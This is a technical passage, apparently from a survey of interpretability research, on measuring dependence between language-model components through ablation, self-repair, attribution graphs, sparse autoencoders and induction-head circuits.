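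McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that use its output. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, like the backup in the invented network. They named this response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less, like the suppressor in the invented network.

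The compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. It was also fairly predictable from the ablated layer's direct effect, which accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation at layer 23 of 32. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so nearly all their importance must come from what later layers do with their output. One would expect this of entrenched parts, though the total effect doesn't measure how many later layers are involved.

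When an earlier attention layer was ablated, the direct effects of later attention layers hardly changed, except in the layer that compensated. The other layers may not use the ablated layer's output, but McGrath and colleagues point out that the compensating layer may have supplied them with the same information. Ablating one layer at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a component whose effect doesn't change may still depend on the ablated layer.

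### Self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text, and removed single heads where McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B, an open research model, on a million tokens of its own training data. They resampled each head's output and measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

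Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablation removes all of it. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, the formula gives −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, where later components perform worse because of the ablation. They exclude it from their study, but it is the quantity of interest when measuring dependence. A negative score is good evidence of breakage, but breakage can also occur when the score is positive. In the invented network, for example, 0.9 of repair and 0.6 of breakage give a self-repair score of 0.3.

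Many later-layer heads showed self-repair in several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens it more than made up for removing the head, so the model did better without it. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted what ablation would do. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

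One is normalization. Before making a prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. This is almost the same loss as in the earlier example, even though no later component has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

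The other mechanism is erasure, in which a later neuron cancels part of what an earlier head contributes. If the head adds *x* and the neuron responds with −0.7*x*, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. A few neurons often accounted for much of the erasure. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most for the removal of one head offset at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the text. In one layer of a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

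Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 per cent of the neurons in a model's final layer change slightly when an attention head is removed, and that these changes mostly cancel out. The number of neurons that respond could therefore range from a handful to more than a thousand, depending on how large a change counts as a response.

They also noticed informally that ablating previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to trigger self-repair. If so, ablation should measure how much the network depends on those heads more accurately than it does for most others.

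### Breakage behind the repair

To see how much breakage the repair conceals, a researcher can prevent the repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this with the task of completing sentences with the right name, in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They scored a model by its margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. They then removed heads that retrieve the right name and accounted for the result exactly:

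harm = deficit − suppression release − backup response − normalization.

Harm is the fall in the margin, and the deficit is the direct contribution of the removed heads. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict. They do this less once the retrieval heads are removed, which produces the suppression release. The backup response is the net change in all the other components.

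Removing the same number of heads damages some models more than others, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits. The smallest model compensated fully, ending with a margin 0.05 above normal, while the largest ended 0.38 below normal. One reason is that copy suppression normally subtracts an amount equal to a quarter of the margin in the smallest model but only a twentieth in the largest, so weakening it can restore far more in the smallest. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the smallest model hardly uses its retrieval heads.

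In a second experiment, they removed the retrieval heads again but held the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the deficit from losing the retrieval heads' own contribution was 0.89 logits. The harm was 0.48 when the rest of the model could respond freely, 1.32 with the backup heads held, and 1.77 with the copy-suppression heads held as well. The deficit explains only half of that last figure. Most of the rest must be downstream breakage, because the only other source is a change in normalization. In the largest model, the deficit was 0.85 and the harm rose from 0.58 to 1.02.

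These figures are closer to gross breakage than to net breakage. Gupta and colleagues chose which backups to hold fixed by how much they helped, so the components left free were more likely to be ones that did worse. All the prompts also came from 30 templates for a single task. Even so, ordinary ablation of the same heads had shown no sign of breakage, because the harm was smaller than the deficit.

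Compensation can also occur when components are degraded but not removed. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### Ablation as a dose

All of this work treats compensation as a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is a fixed relationship between components that is always present, and that ablation only exposes it.

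In one study, four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The study identified a small core of neurons in each model that much of the verdict depends on, with one neuron in Llama and two in each of the others. Replacing the core's activation with its value on the partner statement reduced each model's total margin for the right verdict by 52.7 to 56.6 per cent. This is a stronger intervention than removal, because it also introduces a signal for the wrong verdict.

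Let *m* be the midpoint of the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. Then any replacement value *v* corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) ÷ Δ.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and Δ is −2. Leaving the activation at 5 gives a dose of 1, which is the intact network. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, where the activation no longer indicates either verdict. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of −1, a full swap to the false statement's value.

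Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later units contribute to the verdict at each dose. Most of the units were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the output of attention heads or MLPs. With the core fixed at a given dose, they replaced the later unit's activation with the value it would have on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in mirror image. The unit's contribution E is the margin lost as a result. They found that

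E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how much the unit's contribution changes as the core's signal increases. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict more strongly as the core's support for it grows.

One neuron in Mistral has its own contribution of about −0.4 and a slope of about −0.4 in response to the core. It therefore contributes about −0.8 in the intact model, opposing the right verdict, about −0.4 when the core is neutral, and about zero after a full swap. In an ordinary ablation study, this neuron would appear to repair about half a logit of damage. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, it has only kept responding to the core at the same rate.

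Of the 81 units downstream of the cores, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½, where they explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, the test is better evidence that the response is smooth than that it is linear, and a curve through the same three points predicted the new values better. The response also levels off beyond a full swap. The law is therefore a good approximation within the range of activations that real statements produce, but not outside it.

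The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and one circuit in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs clearly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different in the whole network. They measured each contribution only by its effect on the verdict, so a unit that relied on the core for another purpose would appear not to depend on it.

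Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on GPT-2's name circuit, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the known backup heads. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. An eighth head didn't fit because its response was curved. It received the core's signal mostly through the copy-suppression head, and when they fixed that head along with the core, the response became a straight line.

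The slope is a useful measure of dependence between two components because its sign separates the components that removal would harm from those that would compensate, and because it doesn't depend on the replacement value within the natural range. The alignment between the core's output and what a later unit reads, computed from the weights alone, predicted the ranking of the slopes by size, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. It didn't predict their signs, which can only be found by intervening.

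### Replacement values that never occur

The dose scale also shows why the replacement value matters so much. In the example with activations of 5 and 3, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4. This sends a signal for the wrong verdict four times as strong as the neuron's normal signal for the right one, rather than simply removing the neuron's signal. Later components may then produce outputs that they never produce on real text, and the researcher would record the result as damage from losing the component.

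Mean ablation is neutral on average if the texts used for the mean are balanced between the two verdicts, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair. If the neuron's activations on a pair are close together, Δ is small, and even a slight gap between the mean and the midpoint produces a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues recorded doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation took one of the two name movers outside the natural range on 8 per cent of the prompt pairs, and the other on 40 per cent. Resampling from a balanced set of statements is also erratic, because about half the draws come from statements with the same verdict and barely change the signal, while the other half reverse it.

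Rushing and Nanda saw a related distortion in normalization. They removed one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it mattered most. The rest of the residual stream was amplified 91 per cent of the time when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, 99 per cent when they used the mean, and every time when they used zero. For another head, in the last layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization at its value in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked, probably because they replaced the core's signal with another rather than deleting it.

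If a later component fails only when the ablated component's output is replaced with a value outside its natural range, the cause may be that the later component can't handle inputs that never occurred in training. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that the later component depends on the ablated one.

### Removing components together

Redundancy remains a problem even when the replacement is realistic. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much single ablations can miss in GPT-2 small. Removing three name mover heads together reduced the margin for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads increased their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The damage from removing all eleven heads together was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

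The backups already contributed something in the intact model, and they contributed steadily more as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' idea of a standing relationship better than the idea of a spare part that switches on. Gong and colleagues prove that a truly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when ablated as an irrelevant component in the intact network, so no score based on those measurements can tell the two apart.

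With two components, the way to detect a substitute is to compare joint and separate removal:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second.

In the six-component network from the previous section, either B or C alone might be enough to keep D working. Removing one then leaves the loss unchanged, removing both raises it by 0.2 nats, and the interaction is +0.2. If D needs both, removing either or both raises the loss by 0.2 nats, and the interaction is −0.2. A positive interaction therefore indicates redundancy, and a negative one indicates that the components are needed together.

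Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by starting from a set of components that the researcher already considers important. They ablate each remaining component twice, once with that set present and once with it removed, and score the component by how much its effect grows when the set is removed. This captures all its interactions with the set at once. For GPT-2 small it takes 284 evaluations, far fewer than testing every pair of heads. The scores ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to 40 per cent, worse than chance, when they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so a head counts as a backup only for particular other heads.

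The method was much less accurate outside this well-studied case. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests covering four kinds of mechanism and compared each head's score with the repair it carried out. The two agreed in direction in 11 of the tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Larger models may also spread the backup work across more heads. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, one head accounted for 90 per cent of the helpful response in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it took 34 heads to reach that share in the 12-billion-parameter model.

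Joint removal matters for any components that might compensate for one another, including features that have persisted since early in training. It can also change what a researcher concludes is entrenched. If removing one head does little harm but removing it along with its backups does a lot, the later components depend on the function rather than on that particular head. Further training could then shift the function to another head without disrupting those later components.

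## Can attribution graphs supply the map of dependencies?

Ablation measures dependence one component at a time. A map of the whole network requires an estimate for every connection between components, and there are too many to test separately. An attribution graph estimates them all from a few runs of the network. For a single text, it is fairly reliable for identifying which components affect which others. It is less reliable for counting how many components depend on a given one, because the count changes with the graph's settings and some kinds of dependence never appear in the graph.

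### The cost of testing every connection

To test whether one component directly affects another, a researcher has to change only what the first sends to the second, because ablating the first would also change everything in between. Each test takes a full run of the network on each of many texts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that the number of runs is the number of texts multiplied by the number of parts tested.

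*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, so testing each one on 1,000 sentences would take over 32 million runs. Testing every pair, to find connections that back each other up, would take more than 500 million runs for a single sentence. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) treats each token that a head reads from as a separate connection. By this count, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million connections on a 100-token text.

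### Estimating an effect from its gradient

Edge attribution patching avoids nearly all of these runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced this method, which scores every connection on a text using two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients in training.

The method needs a normal text and an altered one. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The key on the cabinet", it should prefer "is". Suppose component *u* sends *z* to component *v* on the normal text and *z*′ on the altered one. The score of the connection is

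score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ − *z*) · gradient of the loss with respect to *v*'s input.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The loss is any measure that rises as the model does worse on the task, such as the negative of the model's preference for the right verb. Because *v*'s input is a sum of earlier outputs, replacing *z* with *z*′ changes that input by exactly *z*′ − *z*. The gradient, taken on the normal text, is the rate at which the loss changes with that input. If the connection carries a single number that goes from 2 to 5, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.3.

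This is accurate only if the loss changes at a constant rate from *z* to *z*′. Syed and colleagues checked it against real interventions in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. On two of three tasks, the method still recovered hand-mapped circuits better than earlier automatic methods did, which suggests that finding the most important connections doesn't require accurate scores.

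Estimates can also be far too small. Suppose the loss is 3.5 − *z* when *z* is below 3.5, and zero otherwise. On the normal text *z* is 5, and on the altered text it is 0. Replacing 5 with 0 would raise the loss by 3.5, but the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several blends of the two texts:

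score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ − *z*) · average gradient over *m* evenly spaced blends.

They used five blends. In the example, these put *z* at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where the gradients are −1, −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.6, and multiplying it by 0 − 5 gives a score of 3, much closer to 3.5.

Gradients are also flat when D works as long as it has input from either B or C, because weakening B slightly does no harm while C is intact. Integrated gradients can detect this dependence because blending the texts weakens B and C together. Both may then get substantial scores even though removing either one alone would do nothing. These scores are useful for finding backups, but they no longer estimate the effect of a single removal.

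On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues built circuits from the highest-scoring connections and replaced everything outside them with its value on the altered text. On the subject–verb task, circuits from the plain method failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because the method gave too low a score to the connection from the input to the first MLP. Integrated gradients avoided this problem. But when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, circuits from both gradient methods recovered only about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits from real interventions recovered more than 80 per cent.

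The integrated scores correlated above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, but they ranked the connections better than the plain scores did only among roughly the top 50. That is good enough to find a small circuit, but a count of dependents also includes many connections of moderate strength, which the method ranks less well.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied a similar method to features, which are easier to interpret than heads or neurons. They automatically built thousands of feature circuits for behaviours they had also found automatically. They also improved a classifier by ablating the features that a person judged irrelevant to its task. According to Hanna and colleagues, the version of the averaging in *Sparse Feature Circuits* blends the components' outputs rather than the input texts, which is slower but works about as well.

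All these scores measure an effect on the final loss, so, like load, they can miss dependents inside the network. To count these dependents, a researcher needs to know how much each component affects the activity of each later component.

### How researchers build a transcoder graph

A transcoder attribution graph estimates those internal effects. Ameisen and colleagues build this graph by simplifying the model's computation on a single text so that the direct effects between features are linear.

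Attribution graphs use a simplified model in which transcoder features replace each MLP, usually with around a hundred active per token. The features don't reproduce the MLP's output perfectly, so an error node adds the difference. The simplified model also fixes each head's attention weights and the normalization denominators at the values they had in the original model on the text being analyzed. It therefore gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that text, though it may respond differently to changes.

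Each feature reads the residual stream along a fixed direction. The stream is a sum of earlier contributions, so the feature's score, before any threshold, is also a sum with one term for each earlier node. If no attention head carries the signal,

effect of feature *s* on feature *t* = activation of *s* × (output direction of *s* · input direction of *t*).

*Circuit Insights* (2025) stresses that the activation changes from text to text while the product of the two directions stays fixed. This product is a virtual weight of the kind Elhage and colleagues described. When frozen attention heads carry the signal to another position, their contribution is also linear, and the graph adds it to the arrow.

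Suppose feature X has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.3 to feature T, so it contributes 1.2 to T's score. Feature Y contributes 0.8 and an error node contributes −0.1, for a total of 1.9. If T's threshold is 1, T is active. Removing X lowers the score to 0.7, and T switches off. The graph correctly gives the drop of 1.2 but doesn't show that T falls below its threshold.

The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short text, so researchers prune it. They use the matrix of path strengths to rank the nodes by their influence on the output, then keep the smallest set that accounts for most of that influence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts with the 4,096 most influential features, then keeps enough nodes to account for 80 per cent of the influence and enough arrows to account for 95 per cent. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, pruning leaves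 about one node in ten and one arrow in 500.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but can make a count of dependents inaccurate. On one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95 per cent, 55 at the default of 80 per cent, and 27 at 70 per cent. Pruning removes nodes with little influence on the next token, including any that matter mainly for later tokens. To measure reach, a researcher should therefore use the unpruned graph and set a cutoff on the strength of each arrow.

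### Reading chain depth from a graph

Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". One path starts with a group of features for the word "Analytics". These promote a feature for saying something with A in second place, which promotes features for "DA" followed by another letter, which promote features for the whole of "DAG":

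Analytics → say _A → say DA_ → say DAG → output.

Excluding the output, the chain has three arrows, so the "Analytics" group has a chain depth of 3, "say _A" has 2, "say DA_" has 1 and "say DAG" has 0. Chain depth doesn't count the direct arrow that each group also has to the output, but most of the effect of "Analytics" on the answer goes through the intermediate groups.

To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every activation in one group of features and measured the effect on the other groups. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed "say DA_". The effect on the initials is weak evidence because a direct arrow is almost certain to pass this test when attention is frozen. The effect on "say DA_" is more informative because "say DA_" is two steps along the chain from "Analytics".

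The intermediate steps mattered less than the chain suggests. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the answer. "Say _A" had a clear effect only at minus five times its normal activation, well outside the range where Ahmad and colleagues found that responses follow a predictable line. One reason for its weak effect may be that the "say _A" group has a single feature, while "say D_" has six. The experiments support the order of the steps, but they don't show that "DAG" requires each of them.

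*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tests intermediate steps more directly. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an" because it has already activated features for "accountant". In the graph, these features promote features for saying "a" or "an", which promote the right article. When Hanna and Ameisen ablated the features for the planned word, the model did worse on cases that needed "an". The harm was much smaller when they froze all the other features during the ablation. Most of the effect must pass through those other features, though freezing them all at once doesn't show which ones.

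Longer chains are less certain, so a chain depth of two or three is easier to confirm than one of ten. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the simplified model and the original and compared the effects in later layers. One layer on, the effects pointed in similar directions (with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew substantially with each further layer.

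### What the graph leaves out

Attribution graphs that freeze attention patterns don't show what caused those patterns. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has arrows from "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The graph leaves out anything that only affects where a head attends, which is how a previous-token head helps an induction head. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) still freeze attention in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for making these graphs, and list this as a limitation.

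Error nodes interrupt the chains of dependencies in a graph because they affect later features but have no incoming arrows. If a feature acts on a later one through something the transcoder failed to capture, the effect appears to come from an error node. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens with their best cross-layer transcoder, and 37 per cent with per-layer ones. Draye and colleagues report about 80 per cent for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These averages can hide complete failures on individual prompts. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

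Graphs also leave out inactive features, so they can miss important cases where one feature keeps another inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. When a prompt contains a familiar name, the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph omits them. Ablating the familiar-name features could turn the suppressed features on, and an ablation cascade would then count them as dependents.

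Because of these omissions, the graph leaves out many dependents of a feature that works by directing attention or suppressing other features, but includes most dependents of one that simply promotes later features. It can therefore rank components in the wrong order as well as undercount their dependents.

### Features that switch on and off

Attribution graphs also rely on the assumption that features active before an intervention stay active after it. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) states this assumption when deriving its attribution formula. Li (2026) tested the assumption in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* and found that it usually fails.

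Li studied mainly top-*k* autoencoders, which give every feature a score, keep the *k* highest and set the rest to zero. Suppose *k* is 2 and three features, F, G and H, have scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. The autoencoder keeps F and G. Removing a feature in the previous layer lowers G's score by 0.2, to 2.9, and doesn't affect the others. H now has the second-highest score, so its activation jumps from 0 to 3.0, while G's falls from 3.1 to 0. A standard graph predicts only that G falls by 0.2.

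In five pairs of public autoencoders for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next autoencoder kept in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When this happened, the features that entered or left the kept set accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the total squared change in activations. Their activations typically changed six to ten times as much as their scores.

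Li's remedy, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including the scores of inactive features, and then selects the top *k* again. The result is exact if the model's computation between the two layers responds linearly. The table compares the margin graph with the standard graph on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, where the autoencoders keep 16 of 32,768 features for each token. In the first four rows, the error is relative to the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1.

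| Test | Error of the standard graph | Error of the margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after zeroing one feature (median) | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Activations after halving one feature (median) | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| Activations after reducing one feature by a tenth (median) | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Activations after zeroing all 16 active features | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| Change in preference for the right verb (mean, in logits) | 0.146 | 0.285 |

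The margin graph is much better at predicting which features change, unless many features are removed at once. But it is worse at predicting the model's output, as the last row shows. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model on the subject–verb task and compared the results with 4,893 real interventions. The margin graph's error was higher even than the 0.237 error from predicting no change at all.

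This is because swapping one feature for another can greatly exaggerate the change in the model's activations. In the example, G and H trade places because of a change of only 0.2. In the public top-*k* pairs, the change implied by the entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change. Normally, an opposite change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test kept that error at its old value, so the exaggerated change went into the model uncorrected.

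This makes it risky to count a feature as a dependent just because it switches on or off. In the example, both G and H switch, but G's score barely changes and H's doesn't change at all. H switches on only because the autoencoder has room for two features. The margin graph would count both as dependents of the removed feature. The standard graph would leave out H, and this would be correct for the network, though not for the autoencoder. It is safer to count the features whose scores change by more than a set amount, including inactive ones, and to confirm them by their effect on the model itself.

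Li also predicted a feature's effect two layers later by tracing it through the features in between. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, but only 0.053 when the signal was followed through the model's own residual stream. A chain of features therefore needs to be checked from end to end, even if each link looks sound.

It is unclear how far this applies to other graphs. With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, features crossing zero made up only 5 per cent of the change, and the standard graph's error was 0.075. The transcoders used by Ameisen and colleagues have thresholds, so their features can also jump, but Li didn't test them. The output test covered one task and one pair of autoencoders in a very small model. Li also found that for the 48 interventions needed at one position, rerunning the model took 2.9 milliseconds, while building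 a margin graph took 10.3. Once a researcher has a shortlist of features, ablating them is quicker and more accurate.

### From single texts to the whole network

Entrenchment is a property of a component across everything the network does, but each attribution graph covers only one text. The virtual weights are the same for every text, but they aren't a reliable map of the whole network either, because features share the residual stream with so many others that large weights arise by accident. Ameisen and colleagues checked about 150 million tokens and found that many of even the largest positive weights linked features that were never active on the same token. Counting these connections would give every feature a huge number of dependents that it never affects.

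They therefore adjust each weight for how the features behave on real text:

global strength = virtual weight × average of (source activation × target activation) ÷ average target activation.

Suppose the virtual weight is 0.5. Over 100 tokens, the source has an activation of 4 on ten tokens. The target has an activation of 2 on five of those ten and is otherwise inactive. The average product is 0.4 and the target's average activation is 0.1, so the strength is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 2. This is the source's typical contribution when the target is active, which is close to what a measure of dependence should capture. If the two are never active together, the strength is zero.

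The adjusted weights were easier to interpret, but they leave out signals that attention heads carry between positions. They also miss suppression, because a feature that always keeps another off is never active with it. Because they rely heavily on how often features are active together, a very small virtual weight can become a strong connection.

Another option is to build graphs for many texts and combine them. Merging them into one graph can create false chains. If A affects B on one text and B affects C on another, the merged graph has a path from A to C even if A never affects C. It is therefore better to calculate reach, chain depth and influence for each text and then average them. It also makes sense to count a dependent only if the effect recurs in a reasonable share of the texts where that dependent is active, which would match Wimsatt and Schank's rule of counting only characteristic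 effects.

Features may be too specific to map dependencies across all text. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A role the network uses constantly could therefore look like many minor ones. They had more success with a narrow domain. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the virtual weights made sense. A map of one well-defined set of tasks is more realistic at present than a map of everything.

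The map should also not depend on which autoencoder the researcher trained. Li trained several on the same layers from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one's graph from another's. Li recovered 85 per cent of the graph (by squared size) using all the other autoencoder's features, but 47 per cent using only the active ones. Restoring the 10 per cent of inactive features closest to the cutoff closed about three quarters of the gap. The underlying connections are therefore more stable than the lists of active features, which is another reason to include features just below the cutoff.

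### A small core in the early layers

Kervadec and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a model that could reproduce its predictions, without using features. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Intervening on every connection was infeasible at this scale, so they scored each connection by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of everything arriving at the same point.

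Their search starts from the final state of the last token and works backwards. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring connection that leads into the part already selected, until that part reaches a chosen size. They then set all the other connections to zero and compared the model's predicted probabilities with the original ones. They did this at 26 sizes for each passage.

The predictions were poor with less than 0.01 per cent of the connections and improved rapidly between 0.01 and 1 per cent. About 0.1 per cent of the connections, which Kervadec and colleagues call the *minimal core*, were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1 per cent, the selected part recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability in the full prediction. Adding more connections improved the predictions slowly, mostly through attention in later layers.

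In Qwen3-14B, the early and early-middle layers held 80 per cent of the core's connections. Attention connections made up only about half of the core, although they account for more than 99 per cent of all connections. The core was fairly stable across passages. A fifth of the components accounted for 80 per cent of its connections over all the passages, and for two random passages, about half of the components in at least one core were in both.

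One would expect this if a few early components support much of what the network does, and it fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that early layers matter mostly through their effects on later ones. But Kervadec and colleagues measured how much signal a connection carries, and later components may depend little on a large signal or heavily on a small one. They also tested whether the core is enough to produce a prediction, not how many other components rely on it. An early component could belong to the core because it contributes directly to the final prediction, even if it has no dependents. The core is better used as a list of candidates. A researcher can ablate these candidates one at a time and in groups to count their dependents.

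## How do induction heads depend on previous-token heads?

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, and this is one of the best-studied dependencies between attention heads in language models. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Attribution graphs with frozen attention don't show this dependency, so researchers have measured it from the weights, by ablation, and by controlling parts of the circuit during training.

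### The circuit on a short text

Take the text A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. B followed A earlier, so B is a good guess for the next token. In an early layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds what it finds there to the residual stream:

| Position | Token | Information added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
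| 2 | B | "A came before" |
| 3 | C | "B came before" |
| 4 | A | "C came before" |

In a later layer, the induction head computes a query, a key and a value at each position from the stream. It compares the current position's query with the key at every position to get the attention scores, then copies the values from the positions it attends to. Its query comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the information that the previous-token head added, so the query at position 4 matches the key at position 2. The head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises B's logit. If the text continues with B, the next query matches "B came before" at position 3, and the head raises C's logit.

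Suppose the match gives position 2 a score of 4 while the other positions score 0. The attention weights are then about 0.95 for position 2 and 0.02 for each of the others, so the head promotes B almost exclusively. Without the previous-token head, all four positions score 0 and get a weight of 0.25. The induction head still writes to the stream, but it now promotes A twice as strongly as B, because A appears at two of the four positions.

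Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so an induction head can't use the output of a previous-token head in its own layer. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Information about the previous token can also come from a source other than an attention head. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key also included information from the position before it. The circuit then formed in a single layer. An induction head therefore needs information about what came before each token, which a previous-token head usually supplies.

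### Query, key and value composition

Heads compose when a later head reads what an earlier one wrote. The attention score between the current position *i* and another position *j* is

score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢᵀ W_QK *x*ⱼ ÷ √*d*,

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the stream vectors at the two positions, *d* is the number of dimensions the head works with, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) splits this score to show where an earlier head's output enters. If *w* is what the earlier head wrote and *r* is the rest of the stream, then, leaving out the division by √*d*,

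score = *r*ᵢᵀ W_QK *r*ⱼ + *r*ᵢᵀ W_QK *w*ⱼ + *w*ᵢᵀ W_QK *r*ⱼ + *w*ᵢᵀ W_QK *w*ⱼ.

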